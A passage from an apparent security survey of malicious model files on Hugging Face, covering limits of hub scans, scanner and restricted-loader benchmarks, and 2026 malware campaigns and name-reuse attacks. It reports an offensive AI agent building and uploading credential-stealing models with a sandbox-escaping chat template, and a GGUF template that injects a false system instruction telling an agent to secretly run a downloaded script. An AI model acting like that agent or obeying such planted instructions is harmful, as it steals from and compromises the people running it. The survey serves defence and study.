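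Deletions also make trends hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found the highest shares of malicious files in the first two quarters of 2024 and suggested that attacks were becoming more frequent or sophisticated. That may be true, but older malicious files had been online longer, so Hugging Face and the files' owners had more time to remove them. The site was also growing, so the number of malicious uploads would have risen each quarter even if they had stayed a constant proportion of all uploads.

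A snapshot of a growing site also soon becomes incomplete. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. By the time of Düzgün's scan in November, the number had grown by about 44%.

Outside researchers cannot scan private repositories, and they often skip those whose owners must approve each user. Zhao and colleagues excluded 55,008 restricted models, or 7.2% of their list. An attacker targeting one company has little reason to make a repository public, so these scans may be least likely to find the most carefully targeted attacks.

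Scans of one hub also miss copies on other sites. Hugging Face had disabled all five GGUF repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen found a copy of one still available from Ollama, which distributes models for local use. The copy's fingerprint matched that of the malicious file, and its page showed 173 downloads.

Scans can miss new attack techniques even when the files are public. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues classified GGUF as a format with no known vulnerability to code injection, and MalHug concentrated on pickle and Keras. This was reasonable for attacks that run when a model is loaded, but it meant that MalHug did not check for harmful chat templates. Heise's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that the site's scanners did not mark as unsafe. One scanner apparently failed to recognise a file as pickle. Zhao and colleagues saw no disguised code in any model, but their method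 might have missed it.

Loading a model catches some disguised attacks because the harmful action has to happen eventually, but it may not happen during the test if it depends on a certain input or kind of machine. ModelShield generates an artificial input, such as a random image or a short piece of text, and watches the response. It would probably not have caught the five GGUF models, because they cause harm only after a person or an agent runs a command that the model has produced. Düzgün's search would not have caught a malicious pickle file. Because the methods catch different attacks, adding their counts together would give a better picture than choosing between them if the scans had covered the same repositories at the same time.

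The scans also provide little information about victims. Faisal reports that downloads of the five models rose from 2,428 on 27 November to 2,807 the next day, but the publicity had already begun and some of the new downloads may have come from researchers. In their scan, Ali and Case found a model that gave an attacker remote control. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Nobody knows how many of those downloads led to someone loading the model on a machine with anything worth stealing. JFrog had access to some of the data the attacker collected from the 13 repositories that Hugging Face disabled on 24 November, and found no sign of a real victim.

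## Controlled tests of scanners and restricted loaders

Controlled tests on files with known contents can measure how many attacks a scanner misses, which scans of hubs do not show. The main published tests use pickle files, so their results do not apply to custom loading code.

### Forbidden lists and approved lists

A model scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks which functions they refer to. Many scanners compare these functions with a list of forbidden ones, such as those that start other programs, and warn the user if they find a match, but the user can still load the file. A restricted loader checks the file during loading and calls only functions on an approved list.

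The difference matters most when a file refers to a function that nobody has assessed. If a library update adds a function that runs a system command, a scanner with a list of forbidden functions will miss it until somebody adds it to the list, whereas a restricted loader will block it from the start.

A list of forbidden functions can never be complete, because a pickle file can name any function in Python or in any library on the user's machine. Somebody would have to assess every function in every version of every library, including companies' internal software, and check whether functions that look harmless call dangerous ones. A list of approved functions can be short, because loading ordinary weights takes only a few.

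Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on 84 models they classed as malicious. ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, missed nine, five of which used functions not on its list. The scanner from the 2024 exploit study by Casey and colleagues missed 40, because it checks for only a few system actions and many of the models did harm in other ways.

A longer forbidden list would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. For example, scanners flag fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, because these models use `getattr` to rebuild parts of the network. Some scanners are stricter. Hugging Face's PickleScan combines a forbidden list with an approved one, and Fickling, from Trail of Bits, flags nearly everything outside a short approved list. These scanners can catch unfamiliar functions, but they also flag harmless models that use ordinary library code.

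### The eBay benchmark

In *Beyond F1*, a study for eBay, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three free scanners: ModelScan, Fickling and Promptfoo's ModelAudit. They built 170 pickle and PyTorch test files. Some were variants of the same design, so the researchers grouped the files into 145 families and counted each family once. Of these, 135 were labelled, 70 as malicious and 65 as benign. The other 10 contained deliberately damaged files with no correct answer.

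| | ModelAudit | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings on the 70 malicious families | 70 | 22 | 60 |
| Warnings on the 65 benign families | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Correct "clean" verdicts | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Labelled families without a verdict | 0 | 68 | 25 |
| Decision rate | 100% | 49.6% | 81.5% |
| Precision | 54% | 100% | 55% |
| Recall, among families with a verdict | 100% | 100% | 100% |
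| Median time per file | 0.96 s | 14.3 s | 0.06 s |

Precision is the share of a scanner's warnings that are correct. ModelAudit flagged 70 malicious and 60 benign families, so its precision was 70/130, or 54%. Recall is the share of malicious families that the scanner catches. ModelAudit caught all 70, so its recall was 100%. The decision rate is the share of labelled families for which the scanner returns any verdict. ModelScan returned one for 67 of 135, or 49.6%.

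ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 22 of the 70 malicious families. Its perfect recall covers only those 22, and it caught just 31% of the full set. The paper does not explain why so many analyses were incomplete. The 60-second time limit is unlikely to be the reason, because 95% of runs finished within about 16 seconds.

ModelScan's usefulness therefore depends on what a company does with files that get no verdict. If the company loaded every file that drew no warning, it would let in 48 of the 70 malicious families. If it loaded only files with a clean verdict, it would keep out all 70 but also block 20 of the 65 benign families. That is much better than following ModelAudit's warnings, which would also keep out all 70 but block 60 benign families.

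ModelAudit's precision is less impressive than it looks, because a tool that flagged everything would have had a precision of 52%, the share of malicious families in the labelled set. Fickling flagged all 110 families it judged, so its warnings did not help distinguish malicious files from benign ones.

Lan and colleagues traced all these false alarms to benign files with custom serialization, which rebuild their objects through the same kind of instructions that attackers use. They counted the warnings as wrong because they were testing whether a file was malicious, not whether it could run code. A company that wanted to block every file that could run code might consider many of these warnings correct.

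ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious families, so Fickling could not catch any that the other two scanners had missed. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether Fickling would help on other files. ModelAudit and Fickling both flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan left undecided. A second scanner can thus catch malicious files when the first one fails to, although here it also raised many false alarms.

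#### What synthetic files cannot show

The researchers built the files in each labelled family themselves, so they knew the correct labels. They also chose the attacks, and real attackers may use others or adapt to a particular scanner. The benign files may be just as unrepresentative. If the test set contains an unusually large share of harmless custom serialization, the false-alarm rates will be higher than on the files people normally download.

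Precision on this set also does not indicate precision on a real hub, because about half of the set's labelled families were malicious. Scans of Hugging Face have found much lower rates, with 10 malicious files in every 10,000 near the top of the range. At that rate, a scanner that caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 100 false alarms for every 10 correct warnings, so about one warning in 11 would be correct. On a set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, the same scanner would have a precision of 99%.

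### Tests on real models

Qin and colleagues tested their scanner, DITTO, and three existing ones on 1,051 models, nearly all of them real. They labelled 959 benign and 92 malicious. The error rates in the table leave out files that a scanner failed to analyse.

| Scanner | Files with a verdict | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
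| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

ModelScan again left many files undecided, though far fewer than in the eBay test, where all its verdicts were correct. This time it passed seven malicious files as safe and gave no verdict on about nine more, so it failed to warn about roughly 16 of the 92. Fickling again flagged almost every file. PickleScan caught every malicious file it could analyse, but it could not analyse at least seven others.

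The researchers also looked at the labels Hugging Face shows users. Among the pickle files in their count of popular new models, the site labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and judged them all benign. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models. The "caution" label, applied to a third of the files, also does little to help users decide whether to load a file.

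To reduce false alarms, DITTO examines how a file uses risky functions. It simulates the loading process without calling any of these functions and records what the file would have done with each one. It then removes the routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90% on average, and uses a language model to judge whether the rest looks like normal model reconstruction. A scan takes 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the other scanners.

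DITTO's low error rates probably overstate its accuracy somewhat, because 715 of the 1,051 files came from the study its developers used to identify the weaknesses of existing scanners. The results also depend on which language model DITTO uses. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default, it caught all 92 malicious files. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24, mostly simple attack demonstrations, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it classified every file correctly.

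An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. Even at its measured error rate, DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms in a set of 10,000 files containing 10 real attacks, compared with almost 2,900 for PickleScan.

### Two models that Hugging Face did not flag

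Both researchers and attackers have got malicious files past model scanners. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that would have given an outsider control of the user's machine but that the site had not marked as unsafe. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. It also changed the scanner PickleScan to close one of the gaps the company had found.

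The danger to ordinary users was probably small. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open either file, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of a new technique than an active attack. The case is still good evidence that a file can be unsafe even if a scanner gives no warning. Karlo Zanki, who analysed the models, said lists of forbidden functions were "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner, but the tests on known files support Zanki's point.

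Hugging Face chose to make pickle as safe to use as possible rather than ban it or do nothing. Protect AI's Guardian also scans public repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. A second scanner with different rules makes it harder for a malicious file to escape notice, but it can also add false alarms.

### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch's restricted loader, turned on with `weights_only=True`, permits only the functions needed to rebuild a state dict of ordinary tensors and a few basic types. It imports no new code while reading the file. The setting has been available since 2022 and became the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

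PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained the change in a forum post, *BC-Breaking Change*. The developer called the old default "inherently unsafe" and cited a report that an intern at ByteDance had attacked the company's training runs partly through model checkpoints. The post warned that the change would affect checkpoints of whole models, and that files with NumPy arrays or special kinds of tensor would load only after the user approved more functions.

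#### Models that do not load

Kellas and colleagues measured how often this happens. They were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model used a function outside PyTorch's list. Together, those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Only 36 functions caused all the failures, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

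When a file fails to load, PyTorch's error message lists two options, approving the missing functions or turning the restriction off, with a warning to do either only if the user trusts the source. Approving one function keeps the rest of the protection, but the user has to know whether that function is safe. Turning the restriction off is easier, but it lets the file run any code.

Sometimes a library's developers turn the restriction off for its users. The developers of flair, a text analysis library, did this in the library's code because their models need functions outside the list of allowed ones. PyTorch's default therefore doesn't protect people who load flair models through the library, and they may not know this. One of these models has been downloaded more than a million times. Kellas and colleagues inspected it and found it benign, but Hugging Face's scanner had flagged some of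 its imports as suspicious.

An organisation can prevent such exceptions by setting PyTorch's environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which applies the restriction to every call to `torch.load`, even if a library has turned it off. Models that need functions that the restriction blocks will then fail to load until somebody approves those functions.

#### Flaws in the loader

A restricted loader protects users only if its own code works correctly. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a model file run commands even with the restriction on. The entry lists a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. OSV's *PyTorch* reproduces the original report, which noted that PyTorch's documentation had treated this way of loading as safe.

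PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw and made the restriction the default, so the flaw affected only people who had chosen the restriction themselves for extra safety. By the time the database published its entry on 18 April 2025, 79 days after the release, anyone who had kept PyTorch up to date already had the fix.

A second flaw did affect versions with the new default, including version 2.6.0, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*. Until PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0, a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and possibly run code. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no attacks using either flaw when it assessed them. This is only weak reassurance, because CISA assessed the first flaw on the day it was published (MITRE's *CVE-2025-32434*, 2025) and the second within days of publication (MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747*, 2026).

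Developers can fix such flaws without blocking legitimate models, so they are a less fundamental problem than an incomplete forbidden list. PyTorch still does not treat the restriction as sufficient. Its security policy, which Debian's *SECURITY.md* reproduces, recommends running untrusted models in an isolated environment and says that safetensors "gives the most safety". The restricted loader also does not stop a file from crashing a program or using up its memory.

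### PickleBall

PyTorch uses a single list of approved functions for all models, which is why it blocks harmless models from libraries such as flair. Kellas and colleagues built a loader, PickleBall, that uses a separate list for each library. They reasoned that a pickle file should only need the functions that rebuild the parts of its model, and that the library's source code defines most of those parts. PickleBall can therefore make the list from the source code, without seeing the model file or the program that saved it.

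PickleBall makes two lists, one of the names a file may import and another of the functions it may call. It works through the source code as follows:

1. It starts with the class of model that the library's loading function returns.
2. If the class has its own `__reduce__` method, the tool adds the function that the method returns to both lists. It then looks up the types of that function's arguments.
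3. If the class has no such method, the tool adds the class to the import list. It then looks up the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes.
4. It repeats these steps for every new class it finds until there are none left.

Suppose a speech library defines a `Recogniser` with a tensor of weights and a `Vocabulary` object. The tool approves `Recogniser` for import, finds `Vocabulary` among its attributes, and examines that class too. It never reaches a function that starts other programs, because no part of a `Recogniser` needs one, so a malicious file that called such a function would fail to load.

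The analysis sometimes misses a class that a harmless model uses. Instead of rejecting the model immediately, PickleBall puts an inactive placeholder in place of the missing item and continues loading. It raises an error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder. Some flair models, for example, contain leftover training records that aren't needed to analyse text, so the models work normally without those records.

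#### Results

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and on the same 84 malicious ones. It stopped all 84 and loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), which gave the same answers as with ordinary pickle. PyTorch's loader also stopped all 84, but loaded only 157 benign models (62.3%). The share it failed to load is higher than in the survey of 1,426 repositories, probably because the researchers looked for libraries with their own model classes.

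| Benign models | Number | Loaded by PyTorch's loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 | 63 | 0 | 19 |
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (speech) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| The other 12 libraries | 157 | 157 | 155 |

YOLO accounts for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. The researchers attribute these to inconsistent names, since the same class can appear under its full name in the library and a shortened one in the model file. Excluding YOLO, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 models, or 96%. Fixing the naming problem might eliminate most of the failures.

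PickleBall added an average of 2.6% to the time spent reading the pickle, with a median of 0.42 milliseconds. The comparison used pickle's Python version, which is slower than the optimised C version, so people who now use the C version could see a larger slowdown. The delay would still be tiny compared with the time needed to load a large model. Making the lists took between 9 and 30 seconds per library, and developers need to repeat this only when the library changes.

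#### Limits

Python lets programmers change the type of an attribute while a program is running, so no analysis of the source code can always predict what a model will contain. The lists may therefore leave out something a legitimate model needs or include something it doesn't need. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing up to about 100 lines in each, because their analysis software could not handle some features of Python. They expect better software to make these edits unnecessary.

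PickleBall users must know which library a model belongs to and trust that library's code. The tool does not check the weights for hidden behaviour or prevent a file from overloading the machine.

PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is also less conclusive than it seems, because none of the 84 models was designed to defeat it. Earlier searches for malware had found 82 of them, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. Qin and colleagues later inspected one of the 84, ran it in isolation and concluded that it was benign.

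An attacker who knew PickleBall's lists might try to cause harm by combining approved functions or giving them unexpected arguments. The lists for the 16 libraries let a file import between 767 and 1,816 names but call only 61 to 64 functions, which gives the attacker far fewer options than ordinary pickle does. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack against PickleBall or PyTorch's loader, but had not ruled one out.

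## Reports of malicious and impersonating repositories

Most tests of scanners and loaders use pickle files, but in 2026 attackers mostly used other methods. Security researchers reported five main campaigns on Hugging Face that year. Only one included malicious pickle files, and it also carried the same attack in Python code. The other four used a script that people ran by hand, custom loading code, or chat templates.

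### Early cases

The malicious models that JFrog reported in early 2024 carried their code in the weight files. JFrog later found a similar attack in a model with a more enticing name, DeepSeek-R2, which somebody published while people were waiting for a successor to DeepSeek-R1. Peles reports in *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* that the model installed XMRig, which mines cryptocurrency at the expense of the machine's owner. The file format was a clue that the model was fake, because it used PyTorch's format and DeepSeek publishes its models in safetensors.

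Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes another set of pickle-based files, which installed VShell, a tool for controlling a computer remotely. VShell was made for security testers, but criminals and suspected state hackers also use it. Hugging Face already displayed a warning beside the files. They were too small to hold a useful model, and their names did not imitate a well-known one. One file downloaded its main program from the same repository. The attacker may therefore have used the site mainly to store malware for attacks that started elsewhere. Rapid7 gives no figures for downloads or victims.

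### The fake privacy filter

On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The repository imitated Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but changed the instructions to tell visitors to download the whole repository and run a script.

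HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, which usually involves a near-identical spelling. But "Open-OSS" is a different name from OpenAI's, so checking the spelling would not have helped, and a visitor had to know which account belonged to OpenAI.

The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader, then fetched a command from a public website and ran it, so the attack did not depend on how a computer loads a model. The attacker could change the command at any time without touching the repository, and someone inspecting the repository would not have seen it.

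On Windows, the command led to a program that took screenshots and stole browser passwords and session cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for remote servers. With a stolen session cookie, a thief can enter a logged-in account even if the owner uses two-factor authentication. HiddenLayer therefore advised victims to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it. On Linux and macOS, the script failed without an error message.

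The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits, which is strong evidence that the likes were fake. The evidence about the downloads is less direct because Hugging Face does not show who made them, but somebody who faked the likes had good reason to fake the downloads too. The fake popularity probably helped the repository reach the top of the trending list, where real people could find it.

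The first version of HiddenLayer's report, from the afternoon of 7 May, describes the repository as still trending. Hugging Face had removed it by early the next morning. HiddenLayer does not name any victims.

The attacker had probably been active on the site for longer. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script under another account. All were uploaded on 24 April, and their names mentioned models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Some of the suspicious accounts that liked the fake privacy filter also followed this account. One of the attacker's servers had also distributed malware tied to an earlier attack on users of npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code. HiddenLayer says the two operations may be linked.

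### The false Qwen2 models

Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw in Transformers' kernel feature, discovered a campaign of 31 malicious repositories in autumn 2026. Seven accounts had published them as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, as Antipov reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026). The attacker targeted people who use Xinference and GPUStack to run models on their own GPU servers. Administrators often load a tiny model just to check that a server works, and may not care much who published it.

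The harmful part was custom loading code, so it ran only if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. The most popular of the repositories contained only a script, with no model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. It also removed other people's miners from the machine. Some versions gave the attacker remote control, and a later one could break out of a container (the isolated environment in which many servers run programs) and take over the server.

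The attacker began in September. Pluto Security found the first wave through backup files the attacker had mistakenly left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the related accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. By the time Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular repository, but a copy was still available from a different account.

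Hugging Face's automatic checks had not caught that repository. According to Antipov, the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed what the Python code did.

The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them from the most popular one. Pluto Security warns that these are not counts of infected servers, but it has better evidence of real victims than the other reports do. Researchers saw nine machines, probably in a single cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. The attacker's main wallet had also received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl, so some machines must have run the miner for longer than six minutes.

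Pluto Security attributes the campaign to a Chinese-speaking criminal, based on comments in the code, the location of the servers and the hours of activity. It has not identified the person.

### Models published by an AI agent

On 24 November a new account published files presented as a tuned version of Llama 3.2, a small Meta model. They contained a program for stealing credentials and no weights. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the program. The agent was ARTEX, which is designed for offensive hacking and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

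The agent gave the program three ways to run: custom loading code, two pickle files and a chat template designed to escape its sandbox. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block all three by default. The attack could therefore succeed only if the user allowed custom code, loaded pickle files without restriction or used software that ran templates without a sandbox.

Once running, the program collected passwords and keys from the settings of the server process, along with a token for Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to manage their servers. It then saved the stolen data as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company's network monitoring might easily overlook this upload, since a machine that loads models regularly contacts Hugging Face.

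The agent's own machine was the first to have its data stolen. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model and so published its own OpenAI key, database password and list of tasks. The leak showed that the agent was also running a phishing server.

Over the next five hours, the account published nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader would respond, then a second harmful model under a new account name. The second model had no weight files for a pickle scanner to flag, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The program inside looked for folders and databases that seem to belong to one model-serving system. This suggests that the agent had a specific target, whereas the other campaigns targeted anyone who downloaded the files.

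Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. ThreatRoundup gives no download count, and JFrog found no data from a real victim.

### Two GGUF campaigns

The five GGUF repositories that Düzgün found on 26 November came from two seemingly unrelated accounts, both offering models without safety restrictions. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. Five malicious repositories would be less than 0.1% of that group, but that share is up to 500 times the rate Düzgün's scan found across the whole site.

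An account called Mir2k published two of the models. On 22 November its owner created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting, such as a 27-billion-parameter Qwen4 (Cornelißen's example). The owner probably meant to fill these once the real models came out and people started searching for them. The fake DeepSeek-R2 similarly exploited a release that people were waiting for.

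The other two repositories held working models with a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. At first their chat templates were clean. Faisal reports that the owner replaced the templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. From then on, the models began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it.

That program could record keystrokes and the screen, take pictures with the webcam and steal passwords from Chrome, Edge and Brave, although Cornelißen notes that it could not read entries protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targeted two popular cryptocurrency wallets and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. It was hard to remove because Windows crashed if anyone stopped it.

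The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and advertised them to security professionals. When a prompt contained a phrase that begins many ordinary questions, the model's template added a false system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it secretly. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

ThreatRoundup attributes 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads to Mir2k's models and 482 to timdedid's. The number of infections is probably far lower. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the hidden program without the command to start it. Later users could be infected only if they were on Windows and ran an unexplained command that appeared at the top of every answer. The timdedid attack needed an agent with permission to run commands, and few people are likely to trust a model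 of only 1.7 billion parameters with that job.

All five repositories were still online on 27 November, but Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day. Deleting a repository does not delete copies that people have already downloaded, so Cornelißen advises companies to search their servers and internal collections for the files too.

### Taking over an abandoned name

In each of these campaigns, the attacker had to persuade people to choose a new repository. *Model Namespace Reuse*, written for Unit 42 by Saraf and Balassiano (2025), showed how an attacker could instead take over a name that programs already use, without stealing a password.

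Programs identify a model on Hugging Face by its owner's account name and the model's name. When an owner deletes the account, the account name becomes available again. A stranger can register it, create a model with the same name as the old one and upload different files. Any program that still refers to the old model by name will then fetch the stranger's files.

Saraf and Balassiano illustrate one of two ways this can happen with a fictional company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, the model disappears and programs that depend on it stop working. The developers of those programs at least get a sign that something is wrong before an attacker registers the name.

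Developers see no such sign in the second way. Suppose another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so programs keep working and developers have no reason to update them. If an attacker then registers the old account name and uploads a model, the redirect ends and the same programs start loading the attacker's version without interruption.

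Unit 42 tested the attack on two cloud services that let customers run Hugging Face models with a few clicks. On Google's Vertex AI, the researchers found models that Google still listed as verified although their owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a model with code that would give them remote control, and deployed it. They gained access to the model's container, which had limited reach within Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave them the permissions of the machine running the model and initial access to the customer's cloud account. They removed the code after each test.

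Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that refer to names anyone could register. Some of these references were in documentation, example notebooks or default settings, where developers may not think to look. Kaggle, which Google owns, also offered several models with such names. A company can therefore receive an attacker's files without contacting Hugging Face.

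Google is the only platform involved that is known to have changed its practice. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* says that Unit 42 also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but mentions no change by either. Google's check protects Vertex AI customers but not programs that fetch models directly from Hugging Face. Unit 42 still considered the underlying problem unsolved in September 2025.

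Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the technique with their own models and do not report any criminal use of it. It could still be more dangerous than the campaigns above, because it reaches programs that load a model automatically, with nobody to notice an odd account name.

### What would have stopped these attacks

The table shows how each of four remedies often recommended after such reports would have worked against the 2026 campaigns and against name reuse.

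| Attack | Fixing an exact version | Checking the original publisher's signature | Using only verified accounts | Using reviewed internal copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake privacy filter | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| False Qwen2 models | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AI agent's models | No | Only if the user rejects modified models | Yes | Probably |
| Mir2k's GGUF models | In part | Only if the user rejects modified models | Yes | If reviewers check for hidden data |
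| timdedid's GGUF models | No | Only if the user rejects modified models | Yes | If reviewers read the template |
| Reused name | Yes | Yes | Not on its own | Yes |

#### Fixing an exact version

SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* notes that pinning a model to a commit hash protects the developer even if someone else takes over the model's name. The new owner's files have a different hash, so the load fails instead of fetching them. If the original owner deleted the model, the developer no longer has a working source for it.

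Pinning a version did little to protect users from the 2026 campaigns, because most of the repositories were harmful from the start. Mir2k is a partial exception. A user who pinned the 24 November version would not have received the later template, but would still have had the hidden program on their disk.

Nor does a hash cover anything that the files download later, such as the command that the fake privacy filter fetched.

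#### Checking a signature

Publishers can sign their models so that users can detect fakes and altered files. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a model-signing specification in which one signature covers a list of fingerprints for all of a model's files. The signature therefore protects the configuration, Python code and chat template as well as the weights.

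If OpenAI and Alibaba had signed their models and users had required a valid signature, the fake privacy filter and the false Qwen2 models would have failed the check. But someone who believed the fake model card and followed its instructions would probably have run the script without checking anything.

Signatures help less with modified models. People who want an uncensored version of Qwen know that it will come from someone other than Alibaba, so they wouldn't find a missing Alibaba signature suspicious. Mir2k's owner could have signed the files with their own key, which would have confirmed that the files came from Mir2k but given users no reason to trust them.

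#### Verified accounts

No report mentions a verified-organisation badge on any attacker's account, so a rule of downloading only from verified accounts would presumably have stopped all five campaigns. The rule would also exclude most independent developers. Researchers who study how people remove a model's safety restrictions could hardly work under it, since individuals publish nearly all the models altered in this way.

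It would not reliably prevent name reuse either, because a program that fetches a model by name does not check for a badge, though a person might notice that one had disappeared.

Cornelißen suggests a less strict approach. Users should start from the official website of the company that made the model and follow its link to the hub, which would have kept them away from the fake privacy filter. For a modified model, they should check how old the account is and whether its owner explains how they made the file. The age check would have counted against Mir2k, a new account with 12 empty repositories. Cornelißen adds that downloads and likes do not prove trustworthiness, and the 657 suspicious accounts in the May case support this.

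#### Internal copies

A company can keep approved models on its own server, often called an internal mirror or registry, and have its machines load models only from there. This keeps each model at a fixed version, preserves it if the original is deleted, and stops employees from trying unapproved models just because they are trending.

The mirror protects developers only as well as the review done before each copy. Unit 42 recommends thorough scanning and verification before copying. Scanners alone would have passed the most popular false Qwen2 repository and the AI agent's second upload, but a reviewer who opened either one would have found a script and no model. The GGUF models are harder to detect, because they worked normally and antivirus programs did not flag them. A reviewer would have had to read the chat template and compare the file's size with its table of tensors. Cornelißen points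 out that a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the review.

If an attacker takes over a repository's name, a company mirror that updates automatically by name will download the attacker's version and pass it to everyone in the company under a label they trust. Unit 42 found the same weakness in the catalogues of the large cloud services.

Network restrictions would also have limited the damage in some cases. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. The AI agent's program could then have collected credentials but could not have sent them out. Restricting servers to approved websites would have blocked the later stages of the fake privacy filter. Neither measure helps people who run models on personal laptops, which is where most of the GGUF models probably ended up.

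### How much the reports prove

| Campaign | Downloads | Known victims | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake privacy filter | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | None named | Within a day of its discovery |
| False Qwen2 models | More than 32,000 | Nine machines, owner unknown | Campaign began in September; one copy still online at the end of October |
| AI agent's models | Not reported | None found | Same day |
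| Mir2k's GGUF models | 1,946 | None identified | Three to six days after upload |
| timdedid's GGUF models | 482 | None identified | Five to seven days after upload; a copy remained on Ollama |

The reports are most reliable on what the files did, because the researchers took the files apart and in some cases ran them in isolation. Others could repeat much of this work, and Cornelißen repeated a small part of it with the copy on Ollama. Most of the reports come from companies that sell security products or services, but these companies are unlikely to have invented malware, since anybody could look for it and expose them.

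Their commercial interest matters more in which numbers they put first. The large figures in these reports are nearly always download counts. In the May case, the attacker probably generated most of the downloads. In the Qwen2 case, one repository had more than 28,000 downloads, while researchers saw nine machines mining. The number of infected servers was somewhere between the two, and the attacker's wallet held only $5,000, which suggests that it was much closer to nine.

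The lack of named victims is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem. Someone whose passwords were stolen in May might never connect the theft to a model they tried briefly, and the fake Qwen2 miner disguised itself so that administrators would overlook it. Companies that find an infection often have good reasons not to disclose it.

The published cases probably also overrepresent careless attackers. Pluto Security found its first wave because the attacker forgot to delete backup files, and JFrog learned about the AI agent because the agent stole from itself. The fake privacy filter reached the top of a public list, where security companies were bound to look. An attacker who uploaded one model for one company, with no faked likes and no leftover files, would have left researchers much less to find.

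## Reports of break-ins at hubs and in research infrastructure

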